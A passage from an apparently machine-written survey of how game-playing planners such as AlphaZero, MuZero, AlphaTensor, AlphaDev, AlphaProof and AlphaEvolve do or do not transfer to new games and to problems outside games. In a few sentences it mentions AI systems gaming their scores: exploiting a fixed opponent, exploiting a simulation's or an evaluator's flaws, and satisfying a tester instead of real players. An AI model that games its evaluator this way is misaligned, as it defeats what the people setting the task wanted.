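DreamerV3 takes algorithm reuse much further. Like MuZero, it learns a forward model of its task, and it practises on sequences of events that this model generates. According to Luo and colleagues, its developers used a single training configuration for more than 150 tasks, so they did not have to tune the program for each one. But DreamerV3 learned a new model and a new policy for each task, so it could not use anything it learned in one task in the next.

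General game playing programs use the same solver across different games. The program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and works out its moves from them. Somebody first has to write those rules in a form that the solver can run as a forward model, and the solver can't plan about anything the rules leave out.

A method that works well in one kind of game may work badly in another. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained programs on puzzles such as Sokoban. They argue that AlphaZero's kind of tree search is a poor fit for puzzles with a single goal and no reward along the way, and their experiments with it supported this. They instead used a search that always continues from the most promising option found so far, anywhere in the tree.

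### Small changes to a familiar game

A trained network can fail after a small change to its game. *Schema Networks* (2017) reports experiments with Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Researchers trained a network on the game using A3C, a common form of reinforcement learning, then tested it without retraining on versions that added a wall in the middle or put the target in random places. The ball still bounced as before, but the network struggled because its responses suited the original layout.

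The researchers' own method learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and uses them to work out which actions will earn points. It outscored A3C on every variation, even though they reported only the best two of A3C's five training runs. A forward model can stay accurate when the layout or the target changes, and a planner can use it to find new responses. MuZero might benefit less, because its learned model may have dropped details that matter only under a new objective.

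Some Atari games have alternative modes, which can change the opponents, the rewards or the rules. Luo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments by Farebrother and colleagues in which networks trained on one mode could fail on another. With further training on the new mode, called fine-tuning, such a network may still learn it faster than an untrained network would. A claim that a network "transfers" therefore means little unless we know how much retraining the network received.

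Game-playing systems often handle new levels more easily than new rules. *Witness* (2026), a study of interactive puzzle games, found that the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to layouts that were not used in training but had the same rules.

Aichmüller and colleagues found a larger effect in Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging towers of blocks. After training on problems with fewer than 30 blocks, their network solved problems with 488 blocks without any search. Blocksworld problems of every size use the same four relations, such as one block being on another, and the same four kinds of action, such as stacking, so the network's skill carried over to much larger problems within one domain.

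### Planning in a domain the network has never seen

Most trained planners of this type can't run in a new domain at all, because parts of the network correspond to particular relations or actions. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) removed this obstacle by giving the network a formal description of the domain as part of its input. The description identifies each relation by which actions require, produce and destroy it, instead of by its name.

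In a domain called Gripper, a robot picks up a ball and later drops it somewhere else. In Miconic, a passenger boards a lift and later leaves it. In each case, the first action produces a fact that the second requires, namely that the robot is holding the ball or that the passenger is in the lift. A network that receives only these roles as input would get the same pattern from both domains, so it could learn the pattern in one and use it in the other.

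Mangannavar and colleagues trained a network on seven planning domains and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until each of the eight had been the test domain. The network chose every action without a search.

| How the program chose its actions | Average share of large test problems solved |
|---|---|
| At random among the legal actions, in the unseen domain | 3.3% |
| Network that identifies relations and actions by name, in the unseen domain | 0.0% |
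| GADAR without explicit links between actions and to the goal, in the unseen domain | 0.6% |
| Full GADAR, in the unseen domain | 22.6% |
| Full GADAR, trained on the test domain and six others | 58.3% |

The version that relied on names learned to plan, but could do so only where it already knew the names. In domains it had trained on, it averaged 58.9%, about the same as GADAR. In unseen domains, its first choice was a legal action in fewer than 1% of states.

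GADAR's results on unseen domains varied widely around the average. It solved 68% of the problems in Visitall, where the task is to visit a set of places, but only 4% in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure, so a network that ignores names may be unable to tell which one a package needs next. But GADAR also solved only 3.1% of Logistics problems after training on Logistics alone, so the failure isn't mainly due to poor transfer.

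Training on several domains helped in some cases and hurt in others. A network trained only on Visitall solved 54.0% of Visitall problems, while networks that also trained on other domains averaged 81.1%. In Spanner, training on additional domains lowered the share of problems solved from 85.4% to 47.9%.

Evidence of transfer also depends on the size of the test problems. Random legal actions solved 99.7% of the small Visitall problems but only 6.0% of the large ones, so success on the small ones would have been almost no evidence of transfer.

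An ordinary planner can search any of the domains where GADAR succeeded once it has the formal description, and Mangannavar and colleagues used such a planner to produce their training examples. In a new domain, their network could use some learned judgment to choose actions without searching, but it still needed somebody to supply the rules.

### Networks trained on many games

Several newer systems use one set of weights for many games. Gato, from 2022, is a single network that plays Atari games, controls robots and handles language. This shows that one network can hold many skills, but not that learning one skill improved another. To find that out, researchers have to compare networks trained with and without the other tasks, or test the network on a task they left out of its training.

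SIMA 2 is an agent that uses a keyboard and mouse to follow instructions in three-dimensional game worlds. Its developers also tested it in worlds it had not been trained on. Success there is evidence that the same trained weights can work in a new world. But Luo and colleagues point out that success in an unseen game may come from shared skills, such as navigating or using objects, rather than from working out unfamiliar rules.

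*NitroGen* (2026) describes a network trained to imitate people playing more than 1,000 games. The training data consist of about 40,000 hours of video, much of it from the internet, in which an overlay shows the player's gamepad. To measure transfer, the researchers left one game out of this training, fine-tuned the network on a limited amount of data from that game, and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on that data. They did this for two games, and the broad training raised the share of tasks completed by an average of about 10% in relative terms (for example, from 40% to 44%). The benefit varied by game and type of task.

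| System | What it reuses | What a new game requires | What its developers left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Algorithm | Rules and training from nothing | Nothing: it trained on each game it played |
| DreamerV3 | Algorithm and settings | Training from nothing | Nothing: it trained on each task |
| General game players | Solver | Formal rules | The new game, until it supplied the rules |
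| Gato | Weights, across games, robots and language | Separate tests cover adaptation to new tasks | Nothing, in the demonstration that one network can do all three |
| SIMA 2 | Weights, across 3D worlds | A compatible screen, keyboard and mouse | Some of the worlds |
| NitroGen | Weights, across more than 1,000 games | Fine-tuning, in the transfer test | One game at a time |

A 2026 study that Luo and colleagues summarise compared 120 combinations of model size, amount of gameplay data and variety of game worlds. More data improved performance in the worlds used for training. More variety helped in related worlds but made little difference in distant ones. Early in training, the models improved in almost every world because they were learning the interface. Later gains were limited to the training worlds and similar ones. So a network that learns to turn the camera with a mouse may be able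 to do so in almost any game, but what it learns about one game's monsters transfers less well.

*GameWAM* (2026) took a network trained on Minecraft and tested it without further training in VoxeLibre, a similar game built from blocks. Some of the network's basic control skills carried over. The researchers had to translate the controls, and they left out tasks that used the menus because the two games' menus differ so much. They don't claim that the network would transfer broadly.

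Training on enough games can bring larger gains. *Game2Player* (2026) adapted web games into 568 training environments and collected 307 hours of play by AI models. The resulting network was tested on a separate set of games and tasks from the benchmark *GameWorld* (2026), where its average progress rose from 30.0% to 53.1%. First-time human players reached 82.6%.

Knowledge of how one game works is harder to carry over, as tests of learned forward models show. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), researchers trained networks on recordings of up to 20 games and asked them to predict the next frame in five others. No network predicted more than 3% of the frames exactly. The researchers then trained each network on 1,000 steps of human play from the new games. After that, a network that had started with two games predicted 26.8% of frames exactly, and one that had started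 with 20 predicted 35.3%. The earlier games had made the new ones easier to learn, but the networks couldn't predict a new game until they had seen some of it. (The results come from one training run per condition, and the researchers had developed their method while looking at the same five games.)

Game training can also help with tasks that aren't games. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control network on 223 hours of people playing 20 games, then gave it and the original network the same training on robot tasks. The game-trained network had a success rate of 90.55%, compared with 85.90% for the original, although it did worse on 10 of the 40 tasks. The original network didn't receive an equal amount of other training in place of the games, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from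 the games rather than from additional training in general.

### When training on one game hurts another

Practice on one game may make a model worse at another. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) took a model that handles both images and text, trained it on one game at a time, and then tested it on four: FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes; 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger numbers; Minesweeper; and Sokoban. Each game has its own scoring, so scores are comparable only within a column.

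| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Training on one game improved the score on another in 11 of the 12 cases. In the remaining case, training on FrozenLake made the model worse at 2048 than it had been with no game training. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to make cautious, local moves in FrozenLake, while 2048 requires reorganising the whole board. This is plausible, but the scores in the table aren't enough to confirm it.

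Training on any of the other games raised FrozenLake scores a lot. Minesweeper and FrozenLake both involve avoiding hidden or visible dangers on a grid, but the connection between 2048 and FrozenLake is less obvious. A model that starts with a score near zero may mainly need to learn to read the board and reply with a usable move, which it could learn from any of the four games. Outside the FrozenLake column, training on a different game never raised scores by more than 9.6 points.

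Meng and colleagues also trained the model on six categories of visual puzzle and tested it on held-out puzzles from each. Training on geometry puzzles lowered its score on algorithmic puzzles from 3.6 to 2.5 and on combinatorial puzzles from 7.5 to 4.1. They conclude that training on varied skills transfers broadly, but narrow training can do harm.

They rank the categories by adding up each one's improvements across all six tests, which puts cognition puzzles first with 33.1 points. But 16.7 of those points are gains on other cognition puzzles. If only gains in different categories are counted, algorithmic puzzles come first with 27.8 points, cognition drops to fifth with 16.4, and geometry is still last with 10.5. The evidence that geometry transfers poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that cognition transfers best.

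### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained several language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a version of poker played with a three-card deck. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

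| Model | Average before game training | After imitating 25,000 expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play improved all five models, although it included no mathematics problems. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4%, so most of that model's gain didn't depend on the other two games.

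Liu and colleagues think the models learned general habits of reasoning. For example, a model holding the lowest card might fold after calculating that calling a bet loses two chips on average while folding loses one. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures show that the same habits appear in both kinds of task, but they are weaker evidence that the games caused the improvement in mathematics.

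The choice of opponent also mattered. Training collapsed against opponents that moved at random. When a model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can find a weakness in a fixed opponent and keep exploiting it, whereas self-play forces it to keep reasoning because its opponent improves too.

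Their training method scores a game by subtracting a running average from its result:

*A* = *R* − *b*

Here *R* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *b* is the recent average of *R* for that game and player position. This adjustment matters because one position can have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. Without it, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and their benchmark scores fell.

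Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games and started with Qwen3-4B-Base. They worried that a model could win through rules that apply only to the game, such as "a king beats a queen". They therefore had GPT-4 judge the reasoning in a sample of games and changed the score to

*A*′ = *A* · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where φ runs from 0 for reasoning specific to the game to 1 for abstract reasoning, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 according to whether the reasoning gets worse or better as the game goes on. Suppose that the average result is 0. A win with abstract, improving reasoning scores 1.2, while a win with game-specific, deteriorating reasoning scores −0.2, so training discourages it even though the model won. The formula has an odd effect on losses, however. Abstract, improving reasoning scores −0.8 in a lost game, and the other kind scores only −0.2.

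After this training, the model's score on a set of programming problems rose by about 10 points to 77.9%. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 problems and from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 problems. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each gain is three more correct answers. Removing the ψ term lowered the 2024 score by 6.7 points, or two problems. The training signal also included GPT-4's assessment of which reasoning would be useful elsewhere, so some of the improvement may not have come from playing games.

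Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL with its official code and got a conflicting result on one benchmark. On problems from the 2023 AMC, another mathematics competition, the model's score fell from 50% before game training to 45% after it, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. Even the untrained model's scores differed, so the two teams must have run or scored the test differently. Until somebody explains the conflict, it is better to rely on SPIRAL's gains across many benchmarks and models than on any single score.

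### New skill, or better use of an old one?

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, gives the model some ability in mathematics before it plays any games. But a base model, which has had only pretraining, often fails to use what it has learned. Training on games such as tic-tac-toe might teach the model new ways to reason, or might just make it more likely to reason carefully and give a usable answer.

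Liu and colleagues' results on games favour the second explanation. Their base model won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model also did worse than random play in Kuhn Poker. A model that has read the rules of tic-tac-toe many times should do better than random play, so it was probably failing to turn its knowledge into proper moves.

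They also tested the models on three games left out of training: Snake, a dice game called Pig, and a game of truth and deception. The base model won an average of 19.2% of these games, and the model trained on all three original games won 71.8%. An instruct model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not on these games, won 66.1%. In Pig, the base model won 0.2% of its games and the instruct model won 97.6%. General training can therefore produce most of the improvement over the base model.

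On the benchmarks, the two Qwen base models gained about 10 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned from a strong reasoning model, gained 1.4. If tic-tac-toe and poker taught an important new skill, one might expect the models with more previous training to gain more than this, though they may have already learned it elsewhere.

Better use of existing abilities may not explain all of the improvement. Practice against random opponents also gave the models many chances to produce moves in the right format, and it didn't help. Self-play still improved the DeepSeek model slightly, while imitation of expert games made it worse. A useful test would let the base model try each mathematics problem hundreds of times. If it sometimes solved the problems that the game-trained model solves, the games would mostly have made existing solutions more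 likely, whereas if it never did, that would be better evidence of a new skill.

Both explanations depend on pretraining, so these results don't imply that playing more chess would make AlphaZero better at mathematics. A language model receives poker hands and algebra problems as text and processes both with the same weights, so training it on poker can change how it does algebra. AlphaZero's chess network had no pretraining, and its only input is a chess position, so nobody can give it an algebra problem.

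## How have game planners been put to work on problems outside games?

People can restate some problems in mathematics and computing as games and train a new network to play them. DeepMind has done this for multiplying matrices, sorting numbers, compressing video and proving theorems. Researchers decided what would count as a position, a move and a good result. The planner then played that game much as AlphaZero plays chess, usually with no representation of what the game stood for.

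### Multiplying matrices by playing a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Neural networks and scientific programs multiply matrices constantly, so a cheaper method is worth having. For two 2 × 2 matrices *A* and *B*, the schoolbook method computes the product *C* like this:

- *c*<sub>11</sub> = *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>21</sub>
- *c*<sub>12</sub> = *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>12</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub>
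- *c*<sub>21</sub> = *a*<sub>21</sub>*b*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>*b*<sub>21</sub>
- *c*<sub>22</sub> = *a*<sub>21</sub>*b*<sub>12</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub>

The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. One of his seven products is *a*<sub>11</sub>(*b*<sub>12</sub> − *b*<sub>22</sub>), which he used to compute both *c*<sub>12</sub> and *c*<sub>22</sub> in the resulting matrix.

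Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. The extra additions are worthwhile on large matrices because the entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, and adding two large blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them. If a program multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices by halving their dimensions ten times, the schoolbook method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's takes 282 million.

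*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for these algorithms into a one-player game called TensorGame and trains AlphaTensor, a modified AlphaZero, to play it. The game's state is a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers. For the matrix product *C* = *AB*, each cell stands for one entry of *A*, one of *B* and one of *C*. At the start, a cell contains 1 if the product of its *A* and *B* entries is one of the terms added to get its *C* entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the block has 64 cells, eight of which contain 1.

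For each move, the player picks three lists of numbers, **u**, **v** and **w**, and subtracts the pattern they form:

*S*<sub>new</sub> = *S* − **u** ⊗ **v** ⊗ **w**

The pattern, called a rank-one term, has the value *u<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>* · *w<sub>k</sub>* in cell (*i*, *j*, *k*). Each move corresponds to one multiplication. **u** gives the combination of *A*'s entries to use, **v** the combination of *B*'s, and **w** the places in *C* where the product goes. The goal is to reduce every cell to zero, and each move loses a point, so a higher score means fewer multiplications. Any game that reaches zero also proves that its method is correct, because the subtracted patterns add up to the original tensor.

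The schoolbook method removes a single 1 with each move and scores −8. Strassen's scores −7, but some of his moves look bad at first. His product *a*<sub>11</sub>(*b*<sub>12</sub> − *b*<sub>22</sub>) corresponds to **u** = (1, 0, 0, 0), **v** = (0, 1, 0, −1) and **w** = (0, 1, 0, 1), a pattern with four non-zero cells. Only one of the four matches a 1 in the starting tensor, so playing this move first clears that cell but fills three empty ones, raising the number of non-zero cells from eight to ten. Later moves cancel the extra numbers. A player that tried to clear as many cells as possible would never choose this move, so the game suits a program that looks ahead and has learned to forecast how many moves remain.

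AlphaZero's method needed a lot of adaptation. TensorGame has more than 10<sup>12</sup> possible moves in most interesting cases, so AlphaTensor's network samples moves instead of rating them all. Fawzi and colleagues also trained it on five million puzzles with known solutions, which they made by choosing random moves and adding up the patterns. They had it work on each problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms at once, since a solution to any of them can be converted into a solution to the original. Google DeepMind (2022) lists the new network design, the synthetic data and the use of symmetries among the crucial components its researchers had to develop.

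AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method. For 4 × 4 matrices, applying Strassen's method twice takes 7² = 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a way to do it in 47. But the 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different methods for 4 × 4 matrices, all with 49 multiplications. It did reduce the best known count in ordinary arithmetic for some other sizes, such as from 80 to 76 for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 one.

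The number of multiplications used to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers has since fallen to 48. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presents a method that avoids complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the other operations to 204, but does not report a measured gain in speed.

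The second of these methods works in any number system that contains one half. AlphaTensor could use only coefficients its developers had listed in advance, for example −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With that list, it couldn't have found a method that depends on halves. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that a preset list can make the program miss efficient methods, and suggest that a later version could search for the list too.

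In another experiment, AlphaTensor earned a higher score for methods that ran faster on a particular chip. The resulting methods ran faster than Strassen's on that chip, even though some used more additions, because the compiler could merge those additions efficiently. Methods tuned for one chip did less well on another. TensorGame's states don't describe the chip, so AlphaTensor learned about the hardware only through the score.

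### Sorting, video and proofs

| System | State | Move | Score | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | The numbers left in the tensor | Subtract a rank-one pattern | −1 per move, sometimes with measured running time | Arithmetic: every cell must reach zero |
| AlphaDev | The program so far, and the memory contents it produces on test inputs | Add one processor instruction | Correct outputs, and either program length or running time | Running the program on the test inputs |
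| MuZero for video | Statistics about the frames, bits used so far, and the target size | A compression setting from 0 to 255 for the next frame | +1 or −1 for doing better or worse than its own past average | The video encoder, which measures quality and size |
| AlphaProof | The facts and remaining goals in an unfinished proof | A proof step, written as text | −1 per step | The core of the proof-checking program Lean |

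Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, used AlphaDev to improve the short routines that sort three, four or five items, which larger sorting programs call many times. AlphaDev's routines used 17 instructions for three items and 42 for five, compared with 18 and 46 in the best human versions. For four items, both used 28. One saving came from a step where the human routine computes the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C*. An earlier step has already ensured that *B* is no larger than *C*, so it is enough to compute the smaller of *A* and *B*.

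A widely used standard library adopted AlphaDev's sorting routines after they were translated into C++. They made sorting up to 70% faster for sequences of five items, but only about 1.7% faster for those of more than 250,000. Mankowitz and colleagues also found such routines without planning, using a search that made random changes to a program. When it started from a near-optimal human routine, this search matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length sorts and used less computing power. AlphaDev was better at starting from nothing and at producing programs that had to take different paths for different inputs.

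A video compression program chooses how coarsely to store each frame. Using too much of the file on a quiet opening leaves too little for a later action scene, so the program needs to plan somewhat. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues used MuZero for this task in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), because nobody has a simple formula for how one frame's setting affects the others, and MuZero can learn its forward model from experience.

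The hard part was defining a score, because users want the best quality that fits within a size limit, which isn't naturally a win or a loss. Mandhane and colleagues made it one by having the program compete against its own past average on the same video. If both the new attempt and the past average stay within the limit, the program gets +1 for better quality and −1 for worse. If either exceeds the limit, it gets +1 for reducing the excess and −1 for increasing it. Google DeepMind (2022) describes this as converting a rich set of requirements into a simple signal.

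On 3,062 test clips, the program used 4.72% fewer bits than the standard encoder at the same quality, measured by the numerical error in each pixel. A variant that was also rewarded for smaller files saved 6.28% by the same measure. On VMAF, which is meant to reflect what viewers perceive, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%, so much of the gain depended on the choice of quality measure. Google DeepMind (2023) reported a 4% reduction in its work with YouTube.

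During training, the video program used MuZero's tree search, with 200 simulations per choice. That is too slow for an encoder, so in these tests the finished program used the network's top-rated setting directly, without searching.

AlphaProof comes closest to working in a domain that people would call broad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained it to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). Unlike chess games, proofs have no common starting point, so AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

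AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, taking two to three days over each, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, in the silver-medal range. Experts translated the problems into a formal language by hand, because a mistranslation could have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong statement. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

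AlphaProof proved more statements when it had more computing power, but somebody had to write each one in Lean first. On past Olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one of Google's chips and 43.7% with twelve hours. It reached 58.3% with much more computing, which it used to practise on variants of each problem.

### What a problem needs

These cases suggest four conditions for restating a problem as a game:

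- **A compact state.** A manageable set of numbers or symbols has to contain whatever matters for the next choice. For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor's state is a block of 4,096 numbers.
- **Known or learnable dynamics.** Either somebody can write down what each move does, as in TensorGame, or a program can learn it from examples, as in video compression.
- **A cheap and reliable score.** A computer has to be able to tell good results from bad ones, and a high score has to mean that people got what they wanted. Some expense is tolerable. AlphaDev measured the real running time of fewer than 0.002% of its programs and relied on a learned forecast for the rest.
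- **Many trials.** AlphaDev explored up to 12 million programs for a single task.

Hubert and colleagues similarly attribute the power of AlphaZero and its descendants to large-scale trial and error in environments that can verify the results.

Running a company meets none of the four conditions. Its state includes what customers will want next year, what competitors are planning and which employees are about to resign, and most of that isn't in any database. Nobody can write down how a price cut will change these things. This quarter's profit is easy to measure but is a poor score, because it may come from cutting the research that next decade's profit depends on. Trials are also far too slow, since a company that made one major decision every quarter would need three million years to make 12 million of them. Nor can a company repeat a year with different decisions, whereas Mandhane and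 colleagues could compress the same video again with different settings.

A planner could run many trials in a simulated company, but it would also exploit the simulation's mistakes, as the agent trained in an imitation of Doom did. Parts of a company's work, such as planning delivery routes, are more promising. Route planning has a fairly compact state and a score that a computer can estimate.

MuZero removes only one of these obstacles, the need to be given the rules. When DeepMind announced plans to use it on video, David Silver said of the real world that "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works", according to the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*. MuZero learns the rules itself, but it still needs somebody to supply the score and enough experience to learn from.

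### When a language model writes part of the game

Language models now do some of the translation that used to be entirely human work, such as translating AlphaProof's training problems. AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, instead uses language models to write candidate solutions.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of computer programs that each encode a possible solution. A language model modifies some of the better programs, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best are used in the next round. This is closer to the evolution that produced the five-in-a-row player than to AlphaZero's search, because AlphaEvolve has no forward model that predicts where a series of changes will lead. But the language model's changes are better informed than random ones, because it has learned from a lot of existing code.

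People still define the problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, with a programmer providing the instructions, starting code and evaluator. Writing these can be most of the work. The mathematicians and scientists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, and often worked out what they wanted only after seeing early results.

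A recent result on matrix multiplication shows how the work can be divided. Mathematicians describe the cost of multiplying large *n* × *n* matrices by an exponent, ω, such that the number of operations grows roughly as *n*<sup>ω</sup>. The schoolbook method gives 3 and Strassen's about 2.81. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) proves that ω is at most 2.371177, an advance similar in size to most of those since 1990. Earlier researchers had already reduced the question to a numerical optimisation problem, and AlphaEvolve helped to design a better procedure for solving it. Larger gains probably require new mathematical ideas, according to the same paper. (Methods with such low exponents aren't practical on real computers, as Fawzi and colleagues point out.)

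Given the rules of a card game in English, a language model can also write the forward model, a program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state and checks whether the game is over. Researchers call this program a code world model, and an ordinary tree search can plan with it. This approach could spare people from writing out the rules for a general game playing program.

The search would rely on this program even where it was wrong, as AlphaZero's search would rely on a faulty simulator. One can test the program against records of real games by checking whether it predicts each next position and the result. But if a chess program wrongly treated every position without legal moves as checkmate, the test would miss the error unless one of the recorded games ended in stalemate.

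Some designers limit the damage a language model can do by restricting what it can write. Luo and colleagues describe IF:CARGO, a game in which players state new rules in ordinary language. A language model translates these rules into commands from a restricted set, and the game engine validates each command before running it. This check can stop commands the engine doesn't allow, but it presumably can't detect when a valid command isn't what the player meant.

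### Is the combined system still narrow?

How narrow a system is depends on whether one considers a single run or everything the system could be set to do. AlphaTensor is narrow in both senses, since its network accepts only tensors. AlphaEvolve's language model can write programs about encryption as well as matrices, so people can move it to a new problem without designing a new network. But in each run, a single evaluator defines success, and improvements it doesn't measure aren't rewarded.

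I would call a single AlphaEvolve run narrow in its objective, and the system as a whole fairly general across problems for which somebody can write an evaluator. But a narrow objective doesn't confine a run's effects to the problem people had in mind. AlphaEvolve's candidates are programs that run on real computers, so one that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can score well, just as the distant stone won at five-in-a-row.

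To work on more open-ended tasks, a system would have to produce more of its own challenges and judge more of its own results. AlphaProof already produces some of its own challenges. When it can't solve a problem by searching, it trains on many variants of that problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and then tries the original again. As in self-play, the system practises on material generated for its level. This works because Lean can check a proof of any variant.

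Where no exact checker exists, some researchers use another AI model to provide feedback. In Play2Code, a 2026 system that Luo and colleagues describe, one agent writes a computer game while another plays it in a browser and reports what happened, so that the first can revise the code. A playtester can discover that a door doesn't open, but it is harder to score whether the game is fun. Without a good score, the writing agent could learn to make games that satisfy the tester but that players don't enjoy.

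Mathematical research has the same difficulty, even though proofs are easy to check. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems draw on a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research also requires inventing new ones. Lean can verify a theorem about a new concept, but it cannot test whether the concept was worth inventing.

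## What lets a general learner plan in a domain it was not built for?

People had to define what counted as a state, a move and a good result before AlphaTensor could plan. A general learner has to work out most of this itself. In an unfamiliar game, it has to learn which features of the screen matter, what its actions do and what counts as winning before it can usefully compare plans.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, call this process world model induction. A world model is an internal representation of an environment that an agent can use to simulate what would happen there, so it includes a forward model. Ying and colleagues think people are quick at building one because they don't start from nothing. A mental map of New York is useless in another city, but a general grasp of physics works in both. They express this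 as

*P*(Ω | *e*) ∝ *P*(*e* | Ω<sub>1</sub>) · *P*(Ω<sub>1</sub> | Ω<sub>2</sub>) · …

where *e* is what the learner has observed, Ω<sub>1</sub> is its model of this particular environment, and Ω<sub>2</sub> and so on are its more abstract knowledge.

Suppose a player touches a glowing tile and the level restarts. Either the tile is deadly or a hidden timer ran out. Both explain the restart equally well, but if deadly tiles have been nine times as common as hidden timers in the games this player knows, the deadly tile is nine times as likely to be the cause. The player can touch the tile again to check. Ying and colleagues stress that people choose actions partly to test their guesses like this.

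Superhuman play at Go or Atari games arguably doesn't show that a learner can plan in a domain it was not built for, because such play usually comes from millions or billions of practice steps in an unchanging environment.

### Three definitions of intelligence

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", covers both a system's range and the resources it uses. But it doesn't specify how to compare a system that does fairly well in twenty domains with one that excels in two.

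Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula in 2007 that does settle it. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and measure it by

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> · *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, *E* is the set of all computable environments, and *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones.

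Chess against a particular opponent is one term in this sum. Suppose the shortest program for it is 5,000 bits long. Perfect play then adds at most 2<sup>−5000</sup> to the total. An environment that gives a reward whenever the agent sends a 1 might need only 20 bits, so it can add up to 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about a millionth. If Stockfish got no reward outside chess, a trivial program that always sent a 1 would outscore it by an enormous factor. AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, would get the highest possible score because it uses the same weights to choose its actions. But nobody can calculate *K* for every environment, so the formula isn't a practical test.

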